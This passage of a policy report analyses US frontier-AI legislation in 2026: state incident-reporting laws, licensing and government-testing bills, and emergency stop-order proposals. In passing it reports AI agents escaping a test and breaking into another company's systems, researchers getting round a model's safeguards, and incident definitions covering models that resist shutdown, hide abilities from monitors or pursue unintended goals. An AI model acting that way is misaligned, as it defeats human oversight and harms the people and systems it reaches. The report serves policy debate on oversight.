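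It is unclear what would happen to section 705 if the Act lapsed again. A few sections of the Act are permanent, as the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) explains, but section 705 is not one of them. Yet it gives the president these powers while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". That clause would be pointless if the powers expired with the rest of the Act, so a court would probably let officials use them to finish enforcing existing orders. Starting a new study of the AI industry under an expired Act would be much harder to defend.

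### State reporting laws

CSIS traces the high computing thresholds in state AI bills to Biden's executive order, which is no longer in force. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They put their heaviest duties on large developers, which California defines as those with annual revenue above $500 million. California's law has applied since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027.

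All three require developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. California's reports go to its Office of Emergency Services and New York's to a new office in its Department of Financial Services. The table draws on CSIS and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026).

| Law | Deadline for reporting an incident | Maximum penalty | Outside audit | Protection for whistleblowers |
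| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation | Optional, but the developer must disclose whether it used outside evaluators | Yes, including a way to report anonymously inside the company |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | $3 million for a repeat violation | Optional | None in the Act |
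| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours | $3 million for a repeat violation | Compulsory for large developers | Yes, including a way to report anonymously inside the company |

These laws have a large gap for a defence ministry, because most of the incidents they cover involve actual harm. In California, the theft of a model's weights counts as an incident only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the best American model and hurt nobody, the developer would probably not have to tell California.

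The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it. An AI agent that escaped from a test and broke into another company's computers, as OpenAI's agents did in 2026, would be a borderline case.

California also requires large developers to send the state's emergency office regular summaries, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. This may be the most useful duty in the three laws, since it covers unreleased models and applies even when nothing has gone wrong. But developers assess these risks themselves, so Illinois's compulsory audits are a better check. Whistleblowers can also reveal incidents that a company decided not to report.

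The fines are small for a company with billions in revenue, but a finding that it hid an incident would hurt its reputation and help anyone suing it.

The federal government may try to remove these duties. In December 2025 Trump ordered a task force to be set up to challenge state AI laws in court, and his administration has asked Congress to override them. A bipartisan draft bill of June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would suspend for three years any state law that specifically regulates AI model development. The Future of Privacy Forum expects the three frontier laws to be among the most affected. But Congress has been reluctant, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a much broader proposed ten-year ban on state AI rules.

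### The AI Incident Reporting Act

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a narrower federal bill, H.R. 9477, on 25 June 2026. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, developers would have seven days to tell the commerce secretary about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents. The Commerce Department would have to pass the most serious reports to congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours. It would consult developers and other experts before deciding which models the law covered.

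The bill would fill much of the gap in the state laws. Theft of a model's weights would count as a security breach even if no one was hurt, and a company that found its model could break into most operating systems would have to report that as a dangerous capability. The 48-hour rule would also mean that members of Congress would not have to ask, as they did after the June export-control letter.

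However, the bill's effect would depend on the thresholds the department chose, and officials would have no power under it to stop a model. Moran presented this modest scope as an advantage and told Reuters that his bill might pass sooner than the Great American AI Act. If it does not become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it. The FRONTIER Act, a broader proposal, would also require incident reports.

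### Compelled speech

Companies have successfully challenged reporting duties under the First Amendment, which limits compelled speech. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit ruled against two California laws because it thought they probably forced companies to express opinions on disputed subjects. One law required social media companies to report to the attorney general on how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The other required online businesses to assess in writing the risk that their services would expose children to harmful material.

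An AI developer could make the same complaint about a duty to explain how likely its model is to cause a catastrophe. Experts disagree about the likelihood, and the developer may think all such risks are speculative. SB 53 reduces the problem by letting each developer write its own safety framework and set its own risk thresholds, but it still requires the developer to publish them.

The compelled-speech objection is much weaker against incident reports. These state facts, such as that someone copied a model's weights, and businesses have long had to report facts like workplace injuries and chemical spills. Courts are lenient about factual disclosures, especially confidential ones. In 2011 the D.C. Circuit rejected an investment firm's claim that filing its holdings with the securities regulator was unconstitutional compelled speech. The 2024 rule was a mixed case, because red-team results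 are mostly factual but open questions about "risks" could have drawn companies into giving opinions. Legislators can avoid most of the objection by asking what happened and what the tests found, and by keeping the answers confidential.

### Trade secrets and security

Confidential reporting also gives trade secrets some protection. Section 705 makes it a crime for officials to disclose information a company has asked them to keep confidential, unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defence. California exempts incident reports from its public records law. If a government promises secrecy and then publishes a company's trade secrets, the company may be able to claim compensation under a 1984 Supreme Court ruling on pesticide data.

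The 2024 rule would have put descriptions of every leading developer's security measures, and the locations of its biggest clusters, in one government department. Foreign intelligence services would have wanted that information. BIS could have reduced the danger by collecting short summaries and reading the most sensitive documents at the companies' offices, which section 705 allows. That would have cost more and required inspectors who understood the documents. Companies still cannot reasonably use the risk of spying to object to all reporting, because officials also need to know whether the weights are easy to steal.

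### Whether to count computation

A reporting threshold based on computation can miss capable models and capture unremarkable ones. If better methods halve the computation a given ability requires each year, a model as capable as one that once took 10²⁶ operations will need only an eighth as much after three years, well below a threshold of 10²⁶. Cheaper chips bring more companies above the threshold, including some whose models are no longer remarkable. A threshold suited to general models can also be wrong for specialised ones. Biden's order set a threshold a thousand times lower, 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

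Developers can also improve a model after the main training run, for example by fine-tuning it on further examples. The proposed federal rule counted the operations in a "training run", which left it unclear whether later training was included. California's rule is better because it includes later training. But no count of training operations includes the computation a model uses to answer a question, and a model can often give better answers when it runs for longer.

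Computation still has the advantage that a developer can estimate it before training starts. Nobody can test the abilities of a model that does not exist yet, so a law that requires notice of planned training has to use computation, spending or something similar. Errors also do less harm in a reporting law than in a licensing law. If a harmless model falls just above the threshold, a reporting law creates some unnecessary paperwork, while a licensing law could delay the product.

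Legislators can also allow the computation threshold to be updated. BIS expected to revise its technical conditions as the technology changed, and Moran's bill would let the Commerce Department decide which models are covered. California's law provides for regular recommendations on its definitions, but the legislature would have to act on them. The European Union can also designate a smaller model directly if it poses a systemic risk, according to CSIS. An American reporting law could similarly use computation to decide who must give advance notice, and require developers of any size to report a dangerous ability once they find one.

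## Bills for licensing and government testing

Under a reporting law, officials learn that a dangerous model exists, but the developer doesn't have to let anyone else examine it. By early December 2026 members of Congress had put forward four proposals that would require outside examination. Two rely on private testers and two on government staff. None is law, and one is still a discussion draft.

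### The four proposals

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill is the closest of the four to ordinary licensing. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, under a new regulator in the Commerce Department, and that independent organisations would do the testing. They see this as a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. Their comparison gives no threshold for "advanced" and does not list the records testers could demand.

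Schiff argues for compulsion because he thinks voluntary promises don't survive competition. MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* reports him arguing that companies that put safety first risk falling behind those that don't. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had already praised the idea of independent monitors working inside AI companies.

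The SAFE AI Act, a draft by the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies released them or used them internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, could also limit how fast a company's models gain abilities and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that CAISI could use this power to ban fully automated AI research. They consider the draft the strongest of the three they compare, but most of it would take effect only after 18 months. That is more than twice the eight months that passed between Anthropic revealing Mythos's hacking ability and the draft appearing.

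Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. On 19 November she released a summary of a revised version and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. The revised bill still centres on independent verification organisations, which are private testers licensed by the government. It sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally signed on to the revision.

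The American AI Security Act is the narrowest of the four. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on 10 November. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release and again after substantial modifications. The NSA would have 30 days, which it could extend by another 30, to look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release.

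| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | Revised FRONTIER Act | American AI Security Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stage on 5 December 2026 | Announced in the Senate | Discussion draft | Summary published; the July version is the introduced bill | In two House committees |
| What it covers | Advanced models | Frontier models, including those used only internally | Frontier developers; in July, duties grew with revenue and AI spending | "Covered foundation models", under Commerce Department rules |
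| Who inspects | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the company | Licensed independent verification organisations | The NSA |
| What inspectors see | The models they test; further access unclear | The model, before internal or outside use | In July, unredacted records at any time | The model, and information on its training, safety tests and release plans |
| What decides the outcome | Government approval | Government safety standards | The verifier's assessment, with no binding federal standard | The NSA's recommendations |
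| If the review is late | No approval, so no release | Probably no use or release | The company can release anyway | The company can release |
| State laws | Stronger ones survive | Stronger ones survive | Stronger ones survive and weaker ones give way | No reported provision |

### What a licensed verifier would do

The July version of Rep. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the most detailed plan so far for private verification, though she may change its figures. According to her office's *Section-by-Section Summary*, every developer that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious incidents. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. Only companies with more than $5 billion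 in revenue and $10 billion in spending would have to hire a verifier.

The verifier would judge whether the company achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the size and likelihood of both. Suppose a verifier thinks a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of helping someone kill 20,000 people, which gives an expected toll of 20 deaths. If the model speeds up medical research, its benefits could easily exceed that, and it would pass. Another competent verifier might put the chance at one in ten and fail the model. Drug regulators also weigh benefits against harms, but they have data from clinical trials.

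An organisation applying for a licence would have to submit its testing methods and show that it was independent of the AI industry. It would lose the licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the weakness and recommended a fix that the developer ignored. This would give verifiers a strong reason to look for problems, but also a reason to report many minor ones to protect their licences.

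### One model under four laws

Heron is a hypothetical model made by a company with $8 billion in revenue and $12 billion in AI spending over the past three years. Training took 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The company's own tests show that Heron can find and exploit flaws in common operating systems. Its engineers want to start using it on 1 April, and the company plans to sell it to the public from 1 June. Each law is assumed to be fully in force.

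Under the American AI Security Act, the company would have to give the NSA access to Heron by 2 May, or by 2 April to allow for an extension. If the NSA took all 60 days and then recommended a stronger block on requests for attack code, the company would need two weeks to build it, and Heron would go on sale in mid-June. If the NSA had not finished its review by 1 June, the company could release Heron without the block. The engineers could probably start work in April without any review, because the duty begins with release or deployment.

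The SAFE AI Act would apply before 1 April. Government evaluators already working at the company would test Heron before the engineers used it. This matters because a model with Heron's abilities can cause damage before it goes on sale, as OpenAI's escaped agents did in 2026. The engineers could not use Heron if it failed to meet the standards, and even if it passed, CAISI could require people to supervise any AI research it did.

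Under MONITOR, the April plans could probably go ahead because the approval requirement applies to release. An independent organisation would test Heron, and the company could not sell it on 1 June without approval. A slow review would delay the launch, unless the final law treated the lack of a decision as approval.

Under the FRONTIER Act, using the July figures, the company would already employ a verifier with access to its records. The company could release Heron on 1 June even if the verifier thought the safeguards were poor. Officials could intervene only if the risk was catastrophic and imminent, and the July version required the verifier to report such a risk to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, supported the July bill but wanted the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses earlier. That request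 is sensible because the ability to exploit operating systems is worrying well before an attack is imminent.

### Who has the staff to test models?

Gottheimer argues that outside organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. The government also has a capacity problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a proposal for compulsory testing by CAISI that would let developers release a model if CAISI missed its deadline. It concluded that the strength of such a requirement depends on the agency's staffing. The American AI Security Act has the same rule for late reviews, so its strength also depends on staffing.

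The reviews may not need many staff. If ten companies each released three new models a year and substantially modified three more, the NSA would have 60 reviews to do. At 30 days each, about five would be under way at any time, or ten if the NSA always used the extension. With ten specialists on each review, it would need 50 to 100 people. The total depends heavily on what counts as a substantial modification, because companies update their models constantly.

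Recruiting those specialists would be harder than funding their salaries, because AI companies want the same people and pay much more. The government could borrow a method from drug regulation. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees that fund the Food and Drug Administration's reviewers, and in return the agency has committed to target dates for its decisions. A drug does not go on sale automatically if the agency misses its date. A similar arrangement for AI would answer much of the staffing objection to MONITOR and the SAFE AI Act, though companies would still face delays in the first years while the agency hired.

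Fathom proposes that the government license several competing verifiers. Each could improve its own methods, and officials could revoke the licences of those whose work failed. This would probably produce more testers than one agency could hire, but the government would still need a competent office to judge the verifiers. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises the July bill on this point. The bill gave a new under secretary of commerce 180 days to write three sets of rules.

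Private verification also has an incentive problem. A developer that hires its own verifier will prefer a lenient one. Credit ratings had the same problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid agencies to rate the banks' own mortgage securities. The threat of losing a licence helps only if the regulator is prepared to revoke licences. The people best able to test frontier models have often worked for the companies that make them, so a strict independence rule would reduce the number of qualified testers.

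The NSA has the expertise and the clearances, but it also has its own interest in hacking tools. If Heron found an unknown flaw in an operating system, the NSA might want to use it before anyone repaired it. The NSA is also part of the Defense Department, which in 2026 was both a customer of Anthropic and its opponent in court. If the law did not limit recommendations to preventing the listed dangers, military officials might use a review to ask for changes they had failed to get in contract talks. The bill could prevent this by requiring a civilian official to approve each recommendation.

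### Whether approval would restrain speech

A prior restraint is a government order that blocks speech in advance rather than punishing it afterwards. American courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional. Of the four proposals, MONITOR is the most open to this objection. A model answers in words that its developer shapes in training, and under an approval law the public could not read those answers until officials approved the model. An administration that disliked a model's politics could block its release and cite safety as the reason.

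The best precedent for the free-speech objection to licensing concerns encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, and the government required a licence. In 1999 three judges of the Ninth Circuit held that the requirement was an unconstitutional prior restraint, because the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion and lacked adequate safeguards such as court review. The full court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the court could decide. The ruling is therefore not binding. Its reasoning would still help an AI developer, though less than it helped Bernstein, because he wrote his code for other mathematicians to read and people do not read a model's weights.

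Supporters of licensing reply that officials would be regulating what a model can do. In 2001 the federal appeals court in New York upheld an order against distributing a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs. The court accepted that computer code can be speech, but found that the order was aimed at what the program did. A model that can break into a hospital's network is similarly a tool. Courts have not settled whether a model's answers are speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

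Whether a court upheld a licensing law would probably depend on the law's criteria for refusing a licence. In 2002 the Supreme Court upheld Chicago's permit system for large gatherings in its parks, because the rules did not depend on what people planned to say, gave officials clear grounds for refusal and allowed appeals to a court. A law that listed dangerous abilities as grounds for refusal, such as writing attack code, might be upheld for similar reasons, but one that let officials refuse any "unsafe" model would probably be struck down.

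If a court decided that the law did target content, the government would have to meet stricter conditions from a 1965 case about film censorship in Maryland. The censor must act quickly, go to court to justify a ban and carry the burden of proof there. Three years later the Supreme Court held that Chicago's film censors took too long because 50 to 57 days passed before a case reached a judge. The American AI Security Act allows 60 days. Its defenders could argue that a censor can watch a film in an afternoon, while testing a frontier model takes weeks. They could also point out that the developer may release the model once the time is up, a rule that is the bill's weakest feature as a safety measure but would be one of its best defences in court.

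The bill's short list of dangers would also help it in court. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily barred the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case some months later, after others had published similar information. The case suggests that judges may accept a restraint aimed at weapons, though perhaps only while the information is still secret.

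The SAFE AI Act's testing before internal use raises much less of a speech problem, because a company that uses a model on its own computers is not publishing anything. The FRONTIER Act also raises little concern about speech, since companies would not need permission to release a model. A legislator who wanted approval before release could reduce the risk by requiring the government to go to court whenever it refused. Anthropic's draft bill would similarly have the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a dangerous model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

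### Whether large companies would gain

Compliance costs are partly fixed, so they fall hardest on small companies. A $20 million review would cost 0.2% of a $10 billion budget but 2% of a $1 billion budget. A long delay is also more dangerous for a start-up that needs revenue from its next model. It is therefore reasonable to be suspicious when leading developers ask for regulation.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act addressed this by reserving the heaviest duties for companies with high spending. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office argued that smaller firms could then build new technology without "unnecessary federal red tape". But two identical models could get different treatment. If a company with $2 billion in revenue and $3 billion in AI spending had built Heron, it would have needed a safety framework and an annual audit but no verifier, even though Heron would have been just as dangerous.

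The July text also let officials raise the computing and spending thresholds but not lower them, so the law would miss increasingly capable models as training became more efficient. The American AI Security Act could avoid both problems if the Commerce Department used capabilities to decide which models the law covers. But nobody knows what a model can do until they test it, so some small developers would have to pay for tests just to show that the law did not apply to them.

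Small companies may still be better off with a published law than with the secret voluntary framework, because the law could give every applicant the same criteria and deadlines.

### Whether inspectors could leak the model

Giving inspectors access would create new ways for a model or its maker's secrets to leak. NetChoice, a technology industry group, warned that the audits and data-sharing in an earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan "could risk entrepreneurs' trade secrets and private records", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. AI safety groups still supported the audits.

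Even the NSA has lost control of its hacking tools. In 2016 and 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published some of them, and criminals used one in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. An agency that held copies of every leading model's weights would be a very attractive target for foreign spies.

Inspectors can test a model without a copy of its weights, by sending it questions or working on the company's own machines. The SAFE AI Act's embedded evaluators are well suited to this. The American AI Security Act requires "access", which need not mean a copy, and its sponsors could say so in the text. A 2025 Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal went much further and would have made developers hand over weights on request, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

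Test results are harder to protect. A report on Heron might list dozens of unrepaired software flaws, and officials need to read it. Private verification would spread such reports across several organisations. The July version of the FRONTIER Act also let verifiers subcontract specialised work, but it required the under secretary to set up a secure way to submit reports. Officials could read the details at the company and take away only a summary, as with the 2024 reporting rule.

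A foreign intelligence service can already try to steal a model's weights from the developer, and a few vetted inspectors on the premises probably add little to that risk. They can also reduce it, because they may notice weak security that the company has missed.

### State laws

Trahan has changed her position on state laws since July. The first FRONTIER Act would have barred states from placing new duties on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. Her office said in September that frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, opposed the earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan as written, but said that a similar bill with narrower limits on state laws and stronger federal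 powers would be an excellent first step.

The revised version would keep state laws that are more protective and displace weaker ones "to create a federal floor", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). MONITOR and the SAFE AI Act would also leave stronger state laws in force, so Illinois could probably keep its compulsory audits.

Courts would sometimes struggle to decide which law was stricter. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. If a federal law allowed a week but covered many more kinds of incident, each law would be stricter in one respect. Congress could avoid this problem by having the laws compared one duty at a time, so that New York's deadline and the broader federal definition of an incident would both apply.

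A federal floor, which lets states set stricter rules, would deny companies the main thing they hoped to get from federal legislation, a single set of rules. Representative Scott Peters, who supported the July bill, praised it as an alternative to a "fifty-state patchwork". If the American AI Security Act has no clause on whether it overrides state laws, courts would ordinarily leave those laws in force except where they conflicted with it.

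### What the new Congress may do

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses. Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote in December on a package of AI bills. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that some Democrats feared Republicans would use the last weeks of the session to pass a weaker bill.

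*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Democrats could pass any of the four proposals in the House without Republican votes. Most bills in the Senate need 60 votes to end debate, so at least four Republicans would have to join them. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take two-thirds of each chamber, or about 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans if every Democrat voted in favour.

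Trump has given little reason to expect that he would sign such a bill. In September he dismissed industry leaders' calls for regulation and called the idea that AI would take over the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects Democrats to press for frontier safety legislation and sees some bipartisan interest, but thinks divided government makes the legislation's scope and timing uncertain.

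The American AI Security Act probably has the best chance of the four with Trump. It has a Republican sponsor, gives the central role to the agency Trump chose in his June order, and uses the same 30-day period as that order. Trump would still have to accept a compulsory version of something he insisted should be voluntary. Sponsors could improve the odds by attaching the bill to the annual defence authorisation, which presidents seldom veto. Maloy's support gives the SAFE AI Act a start with Republicans, but many of them will find its limits on the pace of AI development difficult to accept.

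Democrats also have to agree among themselves. Ted Lieu, who will be the fourth-ranking Democrat in the House, is drafting his own bill on testing, audits and disclosure. Senator Maria Cantwell, who could return as chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, published a plan in October. It calls for federal safety standards, continuous testing by government and independent experts, and audits before release, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Her plan could combine the SAFE AI Act's standards with MONITOR's outside testers. Hakeem Jeffries, the expected Speaker, has not ruled out a special House committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders oppose the idea because they would lose control of the subject.

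Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster than Congress. Democrats took full control of six more state governments and will hold 30 governorships, six more than before. If Congress later sets minimum federal standards, any stricter rules these states have passed would remain in force, and developers would have to comply with both.

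## Bills for emergency stop orders

A review before release can miss dangers, and some appear only once thousands of customers have connected a model to their own systems, so officials need a way to stop a model that is already in use. In June 2026 Lutnick stretched export-control law to do this. Members of Congress have since proposed powers designed for the purpose, and Anthropic has drafted a version that would require the government to persuade a judge first.

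### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican behind the AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ends in January, according to Broadband Breakfast.

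The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give the Department of Homeland Security 90 days to write a rule requiring companies to maintain the ability to stop a model from running, cut off all users or particular accounts, and shut the system down. The rule would apply to companies that offer AI as a hosted service or something similar and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The system must also have taken more than $100 million of computing to develop, at cloud prices.

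The department could issue a stop order only after a "covered incident". This means that, outside testing, an AI system has:

- interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- done something its developer or operator did not intend, killing at least 10 people or causing at least $100 million in damage;
- hidden an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- gone out of control, which includes pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

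The homeland security secretary makes the decision through CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The order must be proportionate, so it might suspend only some accounts. The company must preserve the model's weights and usage data, warn users and confirm that it has obeyed. CISA then checks this, on site if necessary.

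A company has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider an order but must obey it in the meantime. If the department does not answer within five days, the request counts as refused. The company can also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no expiry date for orders, so a shutdown could last until the department lifted the order or a court intervened.

Companies would face fines of up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day, so the larger fine might not persuade it to stop. The department could also ask the attorney general to seek a court order, which would be much riskier to ignore.

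*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as an answer to the Hugging Face breach and the June shutdown, but the bill might not have covered either. In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's agents began their attack inside a test, and the bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The government could argue that the test ended when the agents reached someone else's servers, but the bill doesn't settle the point. The June shutdown probably involved no incident, because researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards but nobody had reported an attack.

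The bill is also too loosely worded in places. An agent that misreads its instructions and reorganises the wrong database is arguably pursuing an unintended goal. CISA could find such an incident at almost any large AI company, but a full shutdown would be disproportionate.

### Stop powers in the FRONTIER and SAFE AI Acts

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would let the commerce secretary act before any harm occurs if he finds that developing, releasing or internally using a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The model must contribute to the incident by helping to make certain weapons, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control.

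In urgent cases he can issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, without advance notice if the danger leaves no time for it. The company has 10 days to request a hearing, and he must decide within 30 days of the request. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. To keep the restrictions in place after that, he needs a final order, which lasts 90 days and can be renewed only on fresh findings. Violations would bring fines of up to $10 million a day, and people who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years. The risk of prison would probably worry executives more than Lieu's larger fine.

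Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, courts cannot review the evidence until the secretary issues a final order. Lutnick's controls on Fable lasted 18 days, and a similar dispute under the Act could end before any judge considered whether the danger was real. Trahan's November revision may change this.

The SAFE AI Act's sponsors promise "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose a serious and immediate danger, along with due process (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A threat to a single hospital could meet that standard, though it would fall well below the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Schiff's MONITOR Act would also let the government block dangerous models, according to Hashim and colleagues.

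### Anthropic's draft

On 16 October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Its threshold for harm resembles the FRONTIER Act's. But according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for an order to stop a model, and no other federal agency could suspend one. The draft grew out of Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), which would regulate companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, and that have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion.

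AI-safety advocates disliked the draft. Nathan Calvin, one of the fiercest, objected that the judge would not defer to the department, which would have to show that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe. The judge would also have to weigh the harm a suspension did to the developer. Calvin added that the draft seemed to stop states from suspending models, which matters because eight states suing OpenAI have asked for an order against further testing of advanced models until there are adequate safeguards. His comments appear in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi.

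Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that a power to halt models needs safeguards against abuse, but that the bar for using the power must not be so high that nobody ever does. He wanted courts to move quickly, as they can in workplace emergencies. He also said the draft would not displace export controls. If so, the Commerce Department could avoid the judge by sending another letter like Lutnick's, and the main protection in Anthropic's draft would do little.

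Anthropic has since shifted its position. On 30 November Amodei outlined legislation that would let the government block models that independent testing found unsafe, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Representative Greg Casar responded that slowing down was not enough. He and Senator Bernie Sanders want a permanent ban on AI too powerful for humans to control.

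### A judge before the order or after it

American safety law already includes both stop orders that need a judge's approval and stop orders that don't. A federal workplace inspector who finds workers in imminent danger cannot close the site, so the Labor Department has to ask a judge, who can issue a temporary order of up to five days without hearing the employer. A federal mine inspector can order miners out on the spot, and the operator can contest the order later.

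Mowshowitz prefers the approach used in mines. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (thezvi), he argues that workplace hazards are ordinary dangers, while a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. He also says the government can already stop a model first and argue later, as it did with Fable, so a formal power with quick access to a court would be an improvement.

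The Supreme Court has accepted orders without a prior hearing where public safety is at stake. In 1908 it held that Chicago could seize 47 barrels of poultry that inspectors thought rotten, because the owner could sue afterwards. In 1981 it upheld immediate shutdowns of surface coal mines under a law that gave officials five days to answer a request for temporary relief. An AI company would argue that its case is different because its product produces speech. If courts agreed, they might apply the 1965 film-censorship ruling, which requires officials to go to court promptly. The FRONTIER Act's 45 days would then be hard to defend.

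Suppose that stopping a model costs its maker and customers $100 million a day, and that the attack officials fear would cost $10 billion. If the order would certainly prevent the attack, a three-day stop is worthwhile only when the chance of an attack is above 3%, and a 45-day stop only when it is above 45%. A judge whose standard of proof was "more likely than not" would refuse the three-day stop if the chance were 40%, accepting an expected loss of $4 billion to save $300 million.

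Officials should need little evidence for a short stop and much more for a long one. The FRONTIER Act roughly follows this pattern. The secretary can first act on a preliminary judgement, but must show "adequate evidence" at the hearing and make a full written finding to continue the stop. The AI Kill Switch Act requires the same determination whether a suspension lasts an hour or a year. Matching the evidence to the length of the stop also assumes that officials estimate the danger honestly, an assumption that Anthropic's draft deliberately avoids.

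The government's best evidence for a stop order may be secret because it comes from spies or describes a software flaw that nobody has repaired. A judge can read a secret statement from the government and rule within hours, but hears only one side of a technical argument. The FRONTIER Act requires the secretary to give the company all the information he relied on, with no exception for classified material, so officials might leave out their strongest evidence. The AI Kill Switch Act has no rule on secret evidence, so courts might follow a 2014 D.C. Circuit decision about Ralls, a Chinese-owned company that President Obama had ordered to sell wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon. The court held that Ralls was entitled to see the unclassified evidence.

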